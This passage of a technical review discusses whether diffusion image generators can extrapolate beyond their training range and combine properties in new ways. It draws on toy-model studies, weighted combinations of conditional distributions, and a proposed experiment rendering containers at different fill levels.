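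### Values beyond the training range

There is less evidence on extrapolation. Deschenaux and colleagues mostly leave it for future work, although in a preliminary experiment they guided a model to draw faces with green lips, which it hadn't seen in training. The curve that Butt and colleagues fitted to straight and wavy hair also extended to curly hair, but FLUX.1 had presumably seen plenty of curly hair in training, so this result doesn't show that the model itself can extrapolate.

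Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, give a reason to expect difficulty. They study a common way of reaching a new kind of picture, which is to combine the probability distributions of familiar ones:

$$P^{w}(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_a P^{a}(x)^{w_a}$$

where $P^a(x)$ is the probability density of picture $x$ under condition $a$, $w_a$ is the weight of that condition, and $Z$ makes the total probability equal to one. In practice, a program adds up the denoiser's estimates for the different conditions, using the same weights. Guidance strength works in this way too.

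Suppose a model has learned from images of two groups of glasses, with fill levels that average 20 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other, and a standard deviation of 5 points in each. If the levels follow normal distributions, giving the fuller group a weight of 2 and the emptier group a weight of −1 produces levels centred on $2\times50-20=80$ percent, so the formula extends the scale correctly. But 80 percent is six standard deviations above the fuller group's mean, so the network would have to remove noise accurately from images of glasses unlike almost any in its training data.

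Soiffer and colleagues separate two sources of error. Adding up the estimates isn't exactly right while the picture is still noisy, and the network makes mistakes where it had few examples. They found that the second error often matters more, and that a method for correcting the first can make the second worse. They conjecture that in some settings no change to the sampling procedure can efficiently solve the problem for ordinary diffusion models.

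This is a conjecture about particular settings. Deschenaux and colleagues' method also relied on a model's estimates where it had no training pictures, and those estimates were good enough for circles and mild smiles. A model trained with a built-in scale, or one that receives "80 percent full" directly as a prompt, might also behave differently. Still, the argument suggests that steering an ordinary model beyond its training range could fail even if the steering direction is right.

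### From small models to large ones

Okawa and colleagues compare their small models to the mice and fruit flies that neuroscientists study, and caution against applying the findings directly to large generators. The findings may still apply in part, because the small models learn by removing noise, as large diffusion models do, and some of the results also appeared in photographs of faces.

Large models make similar mistakes. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours, but when they asked for a panda in a new colour, the model changed the background or the lighting instead. They suspect that it had seen too few pandas in other colours, much as their small model had seen no small circles. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw empty objects but often didn't when asked, which resembles Park and colleagues'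 hidden capabilities.

Web-trained generators differ greatly from these small models, though. They have probably seen containers at every fill level, so their usual difficulty is more likely to be wording or combination than a gap in the training data like the one Liang and colleagues tested. The small models handled combination fairly well when their training data included some examples of it.

Variety in the training data could also change what a network learns. With one kind of object and two coordinates, a network may have enough capacity to store many separate patterns and little to gain from a common scale. With thousands of objects, a shared pattern for fullness might reduce the training error with less capacity. This is a plausible reason to expect broader representations in large models, but it needs testing, because large models also have more capacity for separate patterns.

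Later work shows that whether a network can combine properties in new ways depends on the details of training. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) used a similar blob task with ordinary feedforward networks, which received separate inputs for $x$ and $y$. One network, given an unseen combination of $x$ and $y$, overlaid training pictures instead of drawing one blob in the right place. Separate inputs for each property are therefore not enough to make a network combine the properties in new ways.

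The precision of the prompt also affects whether a model can combine properties in new ways. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), a transformer-based diffusion model learned to generate all the combinations of simple shape properties withheld from training when its inputs gave exact values for every property. It failed on some combinations when the researchers rounded the values into categories or left some out, and it did worst when they did both. Results from the small models that received exact numbers may therefore overstate how easily a generator trained on web captions can combine properties.

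Toy experiments are better evidence that something can happen than of how often it does. Park and colleagues' five runs establish that a diffusion model can have an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but not whether a particular failure by Stable Diffusion is an example. Liang and colleagues show that a model can combine two properties without having a continuous scale for either, so good transfer between objects doesn't guarantee good interpolation.

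A toy experiment on fullness could answer some of these questions. Researchers could render many kinds of container at known levels, then withhold the middle levels for all of them and the upper levels for wine glasses alone. Graded prompts would test interpolation at the middle levels and combination at the upper levels for wine glasses, while a probe fitted on tumblers would test whether other containers share the pattern. The most useful variable would be the number of kinds of container in the training set. If a shared pattern appeared with 500 kinds but not with five, that would support the idea that variety leads large models to form general representations. If the patterns stayed separate as the number grew, it would be harder to assume that a larger training set is enough.
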